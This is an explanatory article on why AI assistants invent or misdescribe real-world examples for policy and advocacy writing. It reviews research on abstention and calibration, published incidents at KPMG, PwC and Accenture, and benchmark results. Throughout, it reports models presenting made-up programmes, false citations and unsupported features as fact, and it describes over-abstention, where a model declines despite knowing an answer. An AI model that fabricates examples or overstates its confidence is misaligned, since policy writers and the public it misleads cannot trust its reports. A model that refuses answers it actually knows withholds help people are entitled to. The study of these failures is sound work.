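# Training AI assistants to admit when they have no real example for policy and advocacy writing

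## Requests for real examples and the ways an answer can go wrong

People who write policy papers, council briefings and campaign material ask AI assistants for real examples, such as a city that adopted a measure, a programme that worked or an organisation that runs one. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. When the model has no fitting example, it may invent a plausible name for a programme that nobody ever ran, or describe a real programme with features it never had. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Developers try to reduce them in training, partly by teaching the model to admit when it has no real example.

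Most measurements of the problem come from other kinds of names, such as academic references, legal articles and software packages, so it is unclear how far almost all of the figures apply to policy writing.

### What a named example does in an argument

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* (in the translation hosted by the journal Kairos) divides argument by example into two kinds. A speaker can cite something that happened, or make up a parallel or a fable. Aristotle says that making one up is easier because real parallels are hard to find, but that real ones are more useful to a political speaker because the future mostly resembles the past.

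Modern local governments share this preference. The OECD's *Why a toolkit to adopt ideas from other cities?* describes a survey of 76 cities in 43 countries, run with Bloomberg Philanthropies, in which 79% of responding cities had adopted, or tried to adopt, at least one idea from another city. Three quarters cited other cities' accumulated knowledge as a reason, and about two thirds cited economic efficiency. The organisers sent the survey to cities already active in exchange networks, so the share among all cities is probably lower.

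For *Sharing believable stories*, Le Gouais, Foley and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine people in England (planners, councillors, public health staff and developers) about walking and cycling routes. Case studies persuaded when they were "believable stories" set somewhere similar and preferably nearby, and were more persuasive still if councillors could visit. One transport planner worried that an example could backfire. If a developer cited a scheme in support of 3,000 houses, the other side's barristers might dig into it and allege flaws in the data, and "suddenly the case kind of collapses". Nine people is a small sample, but the planner's worry would apply to anyone who has to defend a document in public.

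A named example shows that a measure is feasible, because at least one government found the money, legal power and staff for it. Readers can also check the example by calling the city, asking for the budget and finding out what went wrong. Checking matters because case studies also record policies that failed or had mixed results, as LSE's *How state and local government policymakers can learn from policy case studies* (2024) points out. An example seldom shows whether a measure will work elsewhere. In the OECD's *Assessing which ideas to pursue*, 88% of 67 responding cities relied on their own internal data to judge new ideas, and 72% relied on pilots.

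A false example does neither job but looks as if it does both. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, a 2026 study of answers about Saudi and European data protection law, explains that a made-up article number does more damage than a vague answer because it "carries the surface form of verifiability", so people are likely to copy it into documents that others trust. A programme name with capital letters, a city and a starting year looks just as verifiable. A false name is also more than a clerical error. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which examines 100 fabricated citations at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, distinguishes fabrications from clerical errors by whether the reader can still find the source, which is possible when an author's name is misspelt but not when the paper does not exist.

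### A constructed request

This section uses an invented request, "Name three real city programmes that pay tenants to report empty flats." The city and programme names in the sample answers are also invented, and the discussion applies whether or not such programmes exist.

The request is for three programmes, and they must be real, so an imagined case would not do. It also presupposes, or takes for granted, that at least three such programmes exist. The writer may not know whether they do, which is a good reason for asking.

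### How a model comes to have an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. The model adjusts its internal connections until it captures the patterns in that material, and the result is called a base model. It picks up general patterns that recur throughout the material, such as grammar or the usual form of a programme's name. It also picks up particular facts, such as which city runs which programme, but a small municipal scheme may appear in only one set of council minutes. Saying that a model "knows" an example is shorthand for its training letting it produce the right details reliably.

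Post-training then shapes how the model answers users. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which good answers get a higher score, called the reward, than bad ones. At this stage, a model can learn to answer "I don't know of one", or it can learn to guess, since many common tests give no credit for that admission. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, often including web search. Search helps an assistant find more examples, but someone still has to judge whether a programme it finds fits the request.

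*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In its example, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Another common definition counts any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. A model that faithfully repeats a false press release is hallucinating by the first definition but not by the second. Hallucination here means a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, because falsity is what matters to someone about to publish a brief.

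Abstention is when a model declines to supply the requested item because it does not know one. Declining despite knowing a correct answer is over-abstention, and it deprives the writer of a precedent they could have used.

Whether a model should abstain depends on how confident it is and how well calibrated that confidence is. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Suppose an assistant names 200 programmes and attaches 70% confidence to each. If 140 of them exist as described, the assistant is well calibrated at that level, but the other 60 are still false, and some may already be in somebody's briefing. An error is more likely when a user asks for three names. If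 each has a 70% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

A model can be well calibrated and still know little. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Training can also make calibration worse. OpenAI's plots for its older model GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

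### Four situations behind the same request

The right answer to the constructed request depends on which real examples exist and which of them the model has learned, and the writer cannot see either.

| Situation | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows a fitting example | "Norvale (invented) pays tenants a fee for each confirmed report of an empty flat. Its housing office runs the scheme. I know of only this one, so I can't give you three." | "I have no information about programmes of this kind." |
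| A fitting example exists, but the model does not know it | "I don't know of a city that does this. One may well exist, and housing departments or tenants' unions would be good places to ask." | "The Tessel Bay Vacancy Reward (invented) has paid tenants since 2019." |
| Only near matches exist | "I know of none that pays tenants. Orrin Falls (invented) takes reports of empty flats by phone, but it pays nothing for them." | "Orrin Falls (invented) pays tenants who report empty flats by phone." |
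| No fitting example exists | "I know of none, and a web search turned up none. That doesn't prove that no city has one, but I wouldn't write as if one did." | "Norvale, Tessel Bay and Orrin Falls (all invented) each run such a scheme." |

The good answers to the second and fourth situations have to be nearly the same, because a model that cannot identify a programme usually cannot determine from that alone whether one exists. Search helps, but even a long search can miss a scheme that only a local newspaper covered.

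Experiments confirm that this distinction is hard to make. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, gave five fairly small models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, then checked how well each model's confidence in its own answers sorted them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect sorting, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable questions from unanswerable ones at only 0.54 to 0.67. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false presupposition, that figure fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. The constructed request would also rest on a false presupposition if no such programme existed.

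Telling the models to check the premise first did not fix this, because they then disputed sound premises as well as false ones. A classifier that read the models' internal activations did better on the Reddit questions, scoring 0.69 to 0.78, so the activations contain some information about whether a premise is sound even when the confidence of the answer does not reflect it. One of the five models became hesitant when the question concerned a made-up country. But paying tenants for reports is a plausible idea, so a request for an example of such a scheme is probably more like the Reddit questions than the ones about made-up countries.

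In a related test, *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models could identify the reason for their uncertainty. It put more than 3,500 questions to 18 models without web access. Each model had to answer, report that the question was faulty, or report that the answer was beyond its ability. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how many cases a model caught with how often its label was right. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at identifying faulty questions and 29.0 at recognising its own limits. Claude Sonnet 4's scores were closer together, at 74.2 and 67.4. Versions trained to reason at length often did worse at reporting their own limits. Ren and colleagues suspect that such training makes a model expect a solution more strongly, so when it fails to find one, it reports that the question is faulty.

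Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, and neither test used policy programmes. Many of the faulty questions in Ren and colleagues' set were ambiguous or lacked information, which is a different defect from asking for a scheme that does not exist. Still, the confusion would matter a good deal in advocacy, because a model that treats a gap in its own knowledge as a fault in the request may answer that no city pays tenants for reports. That answer is also an unchecked factual claim, and a campaign against the measure would be tempted to use it.

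Near matches are another difficulty, because someone has to decide how similar an example must be to count. CAHOOTS, a programme that began in Eugene, Oregon, sends a mobile crisis team, typically a health professional and a social worker, to non-violent emergencies in place of the police. Many American cities also run 311 lines, which route non-emergency requests to the right department. Both direct problems to a more suitable service, but the OECD toolkit does not count a 311 line as an adoption of CAHOOTS, because it lacks the defining staff and procedures. An assistant that listed cities with 311 lines as adopters of CAHOOTS would be wrong, even though the cities and their services are real.

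### Kinds of error in a named example

That list would consist of misdescribed examples, which are real policies, programmes or organisations credited with features they lack so that they fit the request. An invented example is a named policy, programme, platform or organisation that does not exist but that the answer presents as real. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) draws much the same distinction for academic references, separating papers that do not exist from real papers cited with the wrong authors, year or other details.

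An answer can also describe a real programme correctly but get the evidence for it wrong. The cited evaluation may not exist, or it may exist but never mention the programme. Even when the source is real and relevant, the reported result may be false. For example, the answer might include the claim that the programme cut vacancies by 18% when nobody measured vacancies. Searching for a programme's name exposes an invented example fairly quickly, but it doesn't reveal these other errors because the name leads to a real programme.

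A single answer can also contain several kinds of error, such as a wrong entity and a fabricated source, so *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers from one model, labels each faulty stretch of text separately. Of these stretches, 58.9% contradicted known facts, 11.1% contained made-up content, and most of the rest were inconsistent with their context.

False academic references also seem to be corrupted versions of real ones more often than outright fabrications. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted citations it could not verify by how closely their titles resembled real ones. It classed 58.3% as probably real papers that had narrowly missed the threshold for a match, 31% as corrupted versions of real titles, 4.7% as distant relatives and 6.0% as outright fabrications. Many papers in the first group may exist. If that group is excluded, corrupted titles make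 up about three quarters of the rest. Even that share may be too high, because a title assembled from a field's stock phrases will resemble some real paper by chance.

If models get programme names wrong in the same way they get references wrong, policy writers should expect more distorted versions of real examples than purely invented ones. This is a guess based on related evidence, and it may not hold when nothing real comes close to the request, because the model then has little to distort.

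A labelled hypothetical belongs to none of these kinds. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish creativity, which is deliberate and need not mislead anyone, from hallucination, which neither the designer nor the user intended. A policy paper can reasonably say, "Suppose a city paid tenants €50 for each confirmed report of an empty flat. With 2,000 such flats and one payment for each, the rewards would cost at most €100,000." This explains the mechanism and sets an upper limit on one cost. It cannot show that any city has managed to run such a programme, so it does not meet a request for real ones, though an assistant may offer it while admitting that it knows of none. The label also has to stay, because if an editor cuts the word "suppose" and someone adds a city's name, the hypothetical becomes an invented example.

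## Invented and misdescribed examples in published policy documents

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience*, a report on how organisations around the world deal with their customers. It focused on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. One chapter gave short case studies, country by country, of companies and public bodies supposedly using such systems. By June 2026, four of those organisations had disputed KPMG's account of them, and KPMG had started removing the report from its websites.

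Most known incidents involve false references. In the KPMG incident, the case studies themselves were wrong, which makes it more useful to anyone who asks an assistant for precedents.

### KPMG's case studies

The Financial Times asked the organisations about KPMG's descriptions, and Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI* reprints the newspaper's article, which includes their replies. Details of the footnotes come from GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an audit by a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations.

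| Organisation | KPMG's description | Reply | Source in the footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, a Swiss bank | AI agents work across investment advice, risk management and compliance, on a platform developed with Microsoft | "factually incorrect" | A real article about UBS and a Microsoft AI platform, which describes nothing agentic |
| Swiss Federal Railways | AI agents help passengers plan, book and improve their journeys | "not accurate" | Apparently the railway's page on combining different kinds of transport, with no mention of AI agents |
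| Transport for London (TfL) | AI agents predict congestion, tailor updates for commuters and coordinate transport | "misleading" | Apparently a blog post about AI in London's transport, with no mention of AI agents |
| NHS Greater Manchester | AI agents predict readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals | "doesn't really align" with the press release behind it | A press release about an AI tool for diagnosing lung cancer faster |

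All four organisations exist, and three of the four sources concern AI, so these examples are misdescribed rather than invented. TfL's reply is milder than the bank's and doesn't rule out that part of the description was true. A KPMG spokesman told the newspaper that the firm was investigating and expected staff to follow its rules on AI, which include having people check content.

GPTZero checked the report's 45 citations, all of which belonged to case studies. Five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had altered details, usually a paraphrased title, but GPTZero's staff could still work out which source KPMG probably meant. The remaining 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero then classified 16 of the 28 altered citations as hallucinations and the other 12 as "unsure". Many of the altered citations named the subject of an article as its author. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *KPMG report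 on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, gives the example of a footnote that names TfL as the author of a Surrey blogger's post about TfL.

GPTZero then compared the 33 traceable sources with the case studies. By a count of its table, 12 sources supported the case study, 7 supported part of it and 14 did not support it. GPTZero calls these findings selective, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, it rated the Mercedes-Benz entry as only partly supported on the grounds that a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source. That reason concerns who wrote the footnote and doesn't establish whether the source supports the claim.

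The two checks often gave different results. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its case study, while six of the 16 that GPTZero called hallucinations did. The UBS article is among the accurate five, so anyone who had checked only whether it existed would have passed a case study that UBS rejects. These numbers are too small to draw strong conclusions from about reports in general.

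The entry for the East Japan Railway Company (JR East) shows how a real source can be cited for an example it does not support. KPMG wrote that the railway used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption. The closest match for the footnote is a 2019 press release in which JR East announced that it had joined the MaaS Alliance, a transport association. The release does not mention AI and predates commercial AI agents by about five years. JR East may have adopted such agents since, but the press release is not evidence that it did.

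KPMG's example of the Dutch telecoms company KPN seems to go wrong over the word "agents". The footnote leads to a Microsoft customer story about KPN's use of OpenAI's models, but the agents in that story are people. A keyword search for "KPN", "AI" and "agents" would still have matched it.

In another entry, KPMG credited the Austrian electricity company Verbund with using AI agents for real-time analysis. The cited press release is about Qurrent, a Swedish start-up in which Verbund's venture capital unit had invested. Qurrent's platform is for commercial and industrial users, but KPMG described it as running smart appliances and charging cars at home.

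In 11 of the 14 failures, GPTZero objected that the source did not show any AI agents. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for companies using agentic AI, and that the tool was "over-complying" by adding agents to whatever it found. The errors fit that explanation well, since most concern the one feature such a request would have specified, but it is still a guess. GPTZero cites no prompt or draft, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI failures, lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. A consultant writing without AI would also have had a motive to overstate the use of agents, because firms like KPMG sell advice on adopting AI.

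GPTZero has a commercial interest too, and ends its article by inviting readers to try its citation checker. This hardly matters for the four organisations in the table, because the Financial Times asked them directly. The evidence for most of the other case studies is GPTZero's reading of the sources, which anyone can repeat.

By the time KPMG withdrew the report, trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had covered it. GPTZero also published conversations in which ChatGPT and Gemini cited it. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls the result "second-hand hallucinations". Suppose a campaigner asks for a railway that uses AI agents, and an assistant with web search offers Swiss Federal Railways and cites KPMG. The assistant would be citing the report accurately, but the example would still be false. Training the assistant to admit when it has no real example would not help much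 here, because it would have found one in a report from a well-known firm.

### Examples in PwC and Accenture policy papers

KPMG misdescribed organisations that anyone could look up. A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines case studies of a product that may not exist. In 2025, PwC Middle East published *Transforming Governance* to promote "Citizen Pulse", which it presented as a way for governments to collect and analyse citizens' feedback with AI. PwC wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were already using the product.

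The footnotes for Denmark, Saudi Arabia and Australia lead to general government websites, and GPTZero found nothing on those sites to support the claims. For the American example, PwC named two users, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration, and cited a 2022 press release from the software company Qualtrics. The release doesn't mention either agency or Citizen Pulse.

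GPTZero concludes that PwC appears to have hallucinated a product, Citizen Pulse, along with four government customers. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, because PwC's Australian firm ran surveys called Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, though they seem unconnected with the later framework. PwC also never defined the term, so a generous reader could take it to mean any real-time analysis of public feedback, which most governments do in some form. GPTZero discusses both readings. On the strict one, Citizen Pulse is an invented example, but it may equally be a real survey that PwC greatly exaggerated.

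GPTZero also concedes that Denmark could be using the framework without saying so publicly. In the KPMG case, the supposed user denied the claim, which is stronger evidence than a failed search of public pages. According to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*, the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings.

Checking the reference list would have given little warning. GPTZero could confirm only two of the 17 references in *Transforming Governance* as fabricated. Another seven were unverifiable or loosely matched a real source, and six were home pages of companies or governments. A home page is a real source with a working link, but it supports almost no specific claims.

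In November 2026 Accenture, a consultancy outside the Big Four, faced similar complaints about a policy paper on AI in African farming that its African arm and IE University in Spain had produced the year before. 中新经纬's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's reporting, lists false citations, misattributed studies and case studies that do not seem to exist. The paper claimed that predictive AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero traced the citation to a study of cocoa growing in Africa. Location is a large part of an example's value to a government deciding whether a method would suit its own farms.

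Accenture said it would correct the paper, and that its review had found human error and no evidence of AI hallucinations. It declined to explain how it reached that conclusion. GPTZero's co-founder replied that the great majority of the errors fit the pattern of AI hallucination. Neither side has published anything that would settle whether AI produced the errors.

### False references in government documents

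In government documents, the errors have mainly been in references. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, South Africa withdrew its national policy on AI after it emerged that six or more of the 67 academic references in it were fabricated. In the United States, the news site NOTUS found in May 2025 that the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) report, a federal assessment of children's health, cited several studies that do not exist. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, described the problem as "formatting issues". ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published work in which 26 of 492 footnotes were faulty.

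Contractors wrote some of the documents. Fortune's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research* (2025) describes a health report that cost a Canadian province nearly $1.6 million and contained errors that may have been AI-generated. Deloitte also gave the Australian government a partial refund for a separate report, and disclosed in the corrected version of that report that it had used one of OpenAI's models.

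Ranking these documents by their share of bad references would mean little, because the counts cover different kinds of error. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* reports that GPTZero counted 16 nonexistent sources among the 27 citations in a report by EY Canada. South Africa's count of six is a minimum and includes only fabrications, whereas the 15 citations that GPTZero flagged among the 89 in Accenture's farming paper may include real publications with a wrong title, date or author. The counts also don't measure how many of the documents' examples were false, since whether a cited source exists doesn't determine whether the claim is true.

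There are fewer documented cases from charities and campaign groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned users of its archives that chatbots sometimes refer them to records that do not exist. Those errors surfaced because users asked the archivists for the records. There is no equivalent check on an invented programme in a campaign leaflet, and a sympathetic reader has little reason to look it up.

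### Limits of incident evidence

The scarcity of advocacy cases may only reflect where people have looked. GPTZero's investigators have concentrated on government reports, academic conference papers and the publications of large consultancies, and they describe an automated search for reports with hallucinated citations. Such a search will miss false examples in a document whose footnotes are correct. It will also miss anything without footnotes, which includes most leaflets and many short briefings. This is partly why the known cases involve faulty references more often than false examples.

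Nobody can calculate an error rate from these incidents either, because nobody knows how many policy documents people have written with AI help, or how many of the examples in them were sound. For academic publishing, Raconteur cites a study in *The Lancet* that found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers, twelve times the frequency in 2023. Researchers could measure this because journal articles have standard references and large catalogues to check them against. No catalogue lists every municipal programme, so a comparable audit of policy examples would require contacting the cities.

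The role of AI is also uncertain in most cases. GPTZero's detector gave an 84% chance that *Transforming Governance* was entirely AI-generated, but the detector is a commercial classifier, and even a correct result would not show where a false example came from. A web address in another PwC report is stronger evidence. It contains a tag identifying ChatGPT as the origin of the link, which shows that somebody used ChatGPT to find at least one source. Faulty references alone are weaker evidence because ordinary citation tools such as Google Scholar also make mistakes, as Toby Murray, a member of the programme committee for the computer security conference ACM CCS, pointed out in May 2026. He added that reviewers were already flagging small errors as possible hallucinations when the cause was unclear.

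Press coverage tends to omit these qualifications. Tech Times UK's headline attributes 31 fake citations to one Accenture report, but the article explains that they came from three papers, two of which were not official Accenture publications, and that they should not be called 31 nonexistent studies. In another case, KPMG wrote in its report that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, while another KPMG publication from the same month said that 71% considered it "a top investment priority". GPTZero found the gap suspicious but allowed that there might be a plausible explanation, and the two phrases do differ. Ward-Brennan's account omits this caveat and says that KPMG contradicts its own data.

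Even when a firm admits to using AI, the public sees only the finished document, not the conversation behind it. The assistant may have invented the example, offered a doubtful match with a warning that an editor later cut, or written a hypothetical that somebody mistook for fact. Each would leave the same false sentence in print, but only in the first case did the assistant fail to admit that no real example was available. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the user asked, what the model answered and whether a fitting example existed, and so far only controlled tests provide all three.

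## How often models invent when nothing real fits

Researchers can count a model's inventions if they know beforehand that nothing real fits the question. They usually make up a name, search for it to make sure nobody uses it, and ask a model about it. The rates of invention range from about 1% to 100%, depending on the model, the subject and the wording, so there is no typical figure. Most of these tests also differ from a request for examples, because the researcher supplies a false name and the model only has to recognize that it is false, whereas someone looking for a precedent asks the model to supply the name.

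### PhantomBench

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 names by recombining parts of real ones. To make 36,901 of these, which they call terms, they replaced half the words in real medical, scientific or legal expressions, sometimes with blended words, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". The other 25,510 are entities, meaning names of particular events, works or places. They made these by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase from the same category, which produced the "Battle for Wagner". The entities closest to the names in a policy paper are the 3,567 elections and 1,854 social issues, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike".

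They then searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, books and other text. They dropped any name that appeared even once and treated the rest as non-existent. A few may still exist, since the collection stops in 2023 and can't contain everything. That hardly matters for entermolecule chemistry, but the same filter would be risky for policy examples, because a real council scheme might never appear in Dolma.

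Two fluent English speakers rated the made-up names about as plausible as rare real ones, though they found the made-up entities less specific. Some of the made-up names are clearly odd, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships".

Some questions asked whether the thing existed, while others assumed it did and asked what it meant, when it began or where it happened. Any answer that supplied information instead of abstaining counted as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the 21 models tested, classified the answers. On a sample of 120, it agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

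Six fairly small open models answered questions about the full set. On average they hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about whether a thing exists and 33.4% of the questions about what it means. Rates varied much more between models than between question types, from 7.3% of all questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Over-abstention explains part of the difference, since the models with the lowest rates also tended to abstain more often on common, real concepts.

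Jung and Gonen tested more models on a smaller set of about 1,000 entities. The table shows how often some of these models hallucinated, in per cent. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
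| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, directly whether something existed hardly helped. It was wrong about 29.3% of the entities when asked whether they existed, compared with only 2.8% of the made-up terms. Event names are built much like programme names, from a stock phrase and a place or person, so a plain "yes, it exists" from such a model would be weak evidence that a programme is real.

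Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate for entities fell steadily from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion. The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on all four questions, although the smaller one's general reluctance to answer may explain some of the gap. Specialised training did not reliably help either. SaulLM 7B, which has extra training on legal texts, hallucinated on 89.7% of questions about made-up legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the general model it was built from. Of two medical models, one did better than its general counterpart and the other did worse.

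Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had some of the highest rates. GPT-OSS 20B seldom went wrong when asked whether an entity existed, but it named a place or otherwise treated the entity as real on two thirds of the "where" questions. It could evidently detect many of the false names, but often failed to when the question assumed they were real. This agrees with results from AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that covers many kinds of unanswerable question. Jung and Gonen report that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining on that benchmark.

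This doesn't mean a model should think less before answering. GPT-OSS 20B's rate on the "where" questions was 80.4% at its low reasoning setting, higher than at its medium setting. These rates exclude responses that ran past the length limit before reaching an answer. The harm may come from what reasoning training rewards, and the extra thinking itself may be harmless or even useful, but comparing finished models can't separate the effects of the training from those of the thinking.

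An abstention can contain a false claim too. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found 23 that made specific claims about related things. Eleven of those, or 17.2% of the 64, included something false or non-existent. Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 28%. Policy writers are likely to meet this error, because a helpful assistant that knows of no city paying tenants for reports will often say so and then offer a "similar" scheme that may itself be invented.

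Jung and Gonen also compared how often models abstained on non-existent, rare and common concepts across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. Abstention on non-existent names correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.755, where 1 is a perfect match) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.322). Most local programmes are similarly obscure, so a model that answers freely about the Battle for Wagner will probably also answer freely about a little-known housing scheme, though the correlation can't show how many of its statements about the scheme would be true.

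### Laws, software and documents

PhantomBench gave the models no ready-made way to decline, but *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, the test on data protection law, let every model answer "no such article" or "unsure". Three freely available models were asked which article governs a given matter. For the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, they were right 94% to 100% of the time. For the much less widely discussed Saudi law, they cited a wrong article 60% to 77% of the time, with little difference between questions in English and Arabic.

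On questions with no correct article, the models abstained 89.3% of the time for the GDPR and 50.0% of the time for the Saudi law. They did worst on deadlines that appear only in the Saudi law's implementing regulations, not in the law itself, where six of nine answers cited an article anyway. Policy examples have the same layers, and a model could just as easily credit a city with a rule that only its regional or national government has made.

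The models also had to state their confidence, which was at least 0.8 for 91% of the false citations. Usage limits cut the test short at 372 of 720 planned responses, so the figures for individual models and question types are rough, but they still show that permission to abstain isn't enough to stop models from inventing citations.

Rates were even higher for software. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) 270 programming requests that were impossible to fulfil as written. The models produced baseless code in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. The remaining 15% were other sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelt package name without telling the user.

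That 54% covers mathematically impossible tasks as well as false names. For plausible but non-existent packages, features and the like, the rate was 88% among models of up to 7 billion parameters and still 61% among those of 80 billion or more. For made-up JavaScript and Rust packages, it was 85% even among the large models. When matching requests did have a solution, the models wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 responses.

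Two thirds of the hallucinations carried no warning, and many included convincing detail. For example, when asked to use a JavaScript package called @secure-io/sanitize, MiniMax-M3 attributed it to Microsoft and listed its options. In another 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the thing might not exist or work, then wrote the code anyway. In 18% of the hallucinations about plausible false names, the model wrote ordinary code with real packages and attached the false name to it, which is similar to misdescribing a real example.

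The wording of a request affected how often models hallucinated. They did so 64% of the time when asked for internal documentation and 43% of the time when the request came from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so other differences between the requests could explain part of the gap. If the pattern holds for prose, "write a paragraph on this scheme for our briefing" would be more likely to produce an invented example than "has anyone tried this?"

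Dasu and colleagues found no simple effect of reasoning either. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for a model of the same size without reasoning. But MiniMax-M3, which reasoned longest, had the lowest rate, at 23%. Its long reasoning also used up its whole output limit on 28 of 361 requests before it gave an answer.

Assistants that search the web work partly from the documents they retrieve. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured what happens when the answer is missing from such documents. Roig generated documents from a database of made-up facts and so knew exactly what they contained. Some questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, and others were about a detail that a particular document lacked.

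With 32,000 tokens of documents, very roughly 25,000 words, the best of 35 open-weight models fabricated answers to 1.19% of such questions. Most of the other strong models had rates of 5% to 7%, and the median was about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models Roig tested had rates of at least 10%, and GLM 4.6 rose from 7% to 70%. These rates are from each model's most favourable setting, so rates in ordinary use could be higher.

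How well a model found facts did not predict how often it made them up. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the simpler questions correctly when the answer was in a document, but made up an answer 53% of the time when it wasn't. A writer who pastes in thirty council reports and asks which one describes a tenant reward scheme could therefore get an invented answer if none of them does.

### Scores of current models

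None of these four tests included the leading models of late 2026. Newer results come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026. It tests factual recall in law, health, business and other fields. Its hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. A model that answers few questions correctly but declines most of the others will therefore have a low rate.

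Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, then Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Artificial Analysis also gives a net score from −100 to 100, in which wrong answers count against right ones and refusals carry no penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The headline results include no figure for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

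If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1, which got 68% right and scored 46, must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply that it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. A writer would get more true answers from Claude Fable 5.1, but also over four times as many false ones. Gemini's pattern looks safer for a campaign or ministry brief that an opponent will read closely, while a writer who plans to check every name might prefer the longer list from Claude Fable 5.1.

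Newer models do not always hallucinate less. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% because it attempted more questions. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found the same pattern in Claude Opus 5, which was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but had a hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50%. Net scores have still risen a great deal. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The current version is harder because the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

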